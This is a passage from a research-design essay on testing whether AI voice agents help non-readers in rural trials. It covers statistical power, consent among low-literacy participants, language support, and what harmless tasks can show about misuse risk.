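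Testing each group separately does not solve the problem. In a study of that size, readers might gain 0.6 standard deviations, which is statistically significant, while non-readers gain 0.45, which is not. The difference between the groups is only 0.15, with a margin of error of about 0.75 either way, so these results would not show that AI helps only readers. Kelly and colleagues advise researchers to test the difference itself, and to say when a study is too small to do this.

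### Practice and local language

People may need practice with AI before they benefit, so the trial should measure uplift on the first day and again after a month, with different tasks each time. Between the two tests, people with the agent could practise on unrelated questions.

Kelly and colleagues warn that if only the AI group receives training, the training itself could explain the result. The control villages should therefore get equally long lessons in using a phone to find videos and ask for help. The researchers should also ask about people's experience with AI before assigning villages to groups, since that experience may affect how much they gain.

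The agent has to work in the local language before measuring uplift is worthwhile. In its Rwandan pilot, GiveDirectly found that leading models' support for Kinyarwanda was inconsistent and often poor, and that the models had much less knowledge of villages than of the capital. Researchers could record readers and non-readers describing the same broken pump and compare how often the agent interprets each group correctly. If it does worse with non-readers, a small extra group of non-readers could speak to a person who types their words into the model. Comparing their uplift with that of non-readers who speak directly to the agent would show how much is lost to poor speech recognition.

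The researchers must use the same version of the agent throughout the trial. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests after an update. The researchers should also test villages with and without the agent in the same weeks.

### Interviews and consent

Researchers can also question participants by voice. *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (Maurya, 2026) compared six ways of asking ten questions, on topics ranging from age to contraception, in a survey of 315 married women in rural northern India. The table shows the average share of questions the women answered.

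| Way of asking | Questions answered |
|---|---|
| Volunteer reading from a paper form | 46% |
| Web form with optional audio | 51% |
| Voice on a web page | 68% |
| Automated voice by phone | 74% |
| Voice agent with a respectful, patient manner | 83% |
| The same, with local dialect and listening sounds such as "hmm" | 89% |

Reading ability cannot explain the low result for paper, because a volunteer read the questions aloud. The women may have been reluctant to discuss periods and contraception with a local person. The volunteers could also explain some of the differences, since each used only one method and Maurya did not assign the methods at random. The sample was also less clearly "low-literacy" than the title suggests, since any married woman without an undergraduate degree could take part, 18% had secondary schooling, and nobody tested their reading.

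The experiment measured whether women answered and did not test whether their answers were true. But it suggests that many people with little schooling will stay on the line with a machine, and that how it speaks to them may matter. In an uplift trial, readers and non-readers should therefore hear the same voice and style. Everyone should also answer the final questions in the same format, because people who have practised with an agent may find it easier to talk to one.

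The women gave spoken consent, but Maurya did not get ethics board approval or tell them that they were talking to an AI system. Maurya explains that people with little experience of AI might have needed training to understand this. That would be a poor excuse in an uplift trial, where participants act on the agent's advice and need to know that it comes from a machine that can be wrong.

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) sets a better standard. It covers medical research, but its rules on consent suit this trial well. An ethics committee must approve the plan before the trial starts, in both countries if the research is international. If people cannot consent on paper or electronically, someone must formally witness and document the consent they give another way.

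Having a witness does not ensure that people understand what they are agreeing to. *A multimedia consent tool for research participants in the Gambia* (Afolabi, McGrath and colleagues, 2015) compared two ways of explaining a malaria trial to 311 adults who were considering it, more than three-quarters of whom had no formal education. One group heard staff explain the trial, and the other watched a video of acted scenes narrated in a local language. Participants signed or gave a thumbprint in front of an impartial witness and then answered recorded questions. The median score was 64% with the video and 40% without it.

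In later discussions, most people who had heard only the standard explanation thought it was morally wrong to leave the trial early, while most who had seen the video knew they were allowed to. In an earlier test of the video, described in *Multimedia Informed Consent Tool for a Low Literacy African Research Population*, people understood random assignment least. Drawing village names from a bag in public might make it clearer. Afolabi and colleagues also found that understanding faded over the following weeks, so staff should repeat the main points before the second test.

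Researchers must also tell participants honestly why they want the results. If one purpose is to assess misuse, they should say so and explain that they do not suspect the participants of anything. The Declaration allows research with vulnerable groups only if it responds to their needs and they stand to benefit. Useful tasks help meet that condition, and so would giving the control villages the agent afterwards. When Cruces and colleagues offered their control group a chance to see the assistant, 62% were interested.

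### What harmless tasks could show about misuse

Poor results on a pump-repair test would be better evidence about misuse than good results. If non-readers gained almost nothing from AI help with the repair, even after a month's practice, they would be unlikely to gain much on a longer, less familiar task. But success with the pump would not show that they could complete a much harder task, because someone with an 80% chance of completing each step has a 33% chance of finishing five steps and only a 1% chance of finishing 20.

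Even the poor result would not settle the question, because a determined attacker might persist longer than a volunteer or attempt something quite unlike the tasks in the trial. The trial would also not measure how many people want to cause harm or how often the agent would refuse to help them.

Researchers could compare their results more directly with existing misuse studies by giving the same harmless tasks to university students. If villagers who can read and students gained similar amounts, results from students would look more relevant to other people who can read. If people who cannot read gained much more than either group, companies would have a reason to stop relying on students alone.

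### A cheaper first step

Adding the reading card to trials already under way would cost far less than running a new trial. The best candidate is the 3,000-person Tanzanian trial of voice-based AI listed in the AEA RCT Registry. If half the participants receive the AI and 20% cannot read, the trial could detect a difference in uplift between those who can read and those who cannot of about 0.26 standard deviations or more. If only 5% cannot read, the difference would have to be at least about 0.47. Both differences are large for a real business or farm, since the Gujarat advice line raised the index of recommended inputs by only 0.13.

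Even so, the card would show whether non-readers use the service at all. With 300 non-readers who have access, researchers could estimate what share use it, to within about six percentage points. If hardly any do, improving the agent should come before a larger trial.

Interviewers cannot show people a card to read over the phone. They could send a text message during the call and ask the person to read it aloud immediately, although a relative might read it for them. Using the card would add very little time to in-person interviews, which the trials of the FarmerChat advice app may include.

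It is best to test reading before a trial starts. But few adults learn to read in a year or two, so a late test would still be useful unless the trial itself teaches reading, as the one in Niger does. The Kenyan FarmerChat trial has only a few months left, so its researchers would have to add the card soon.
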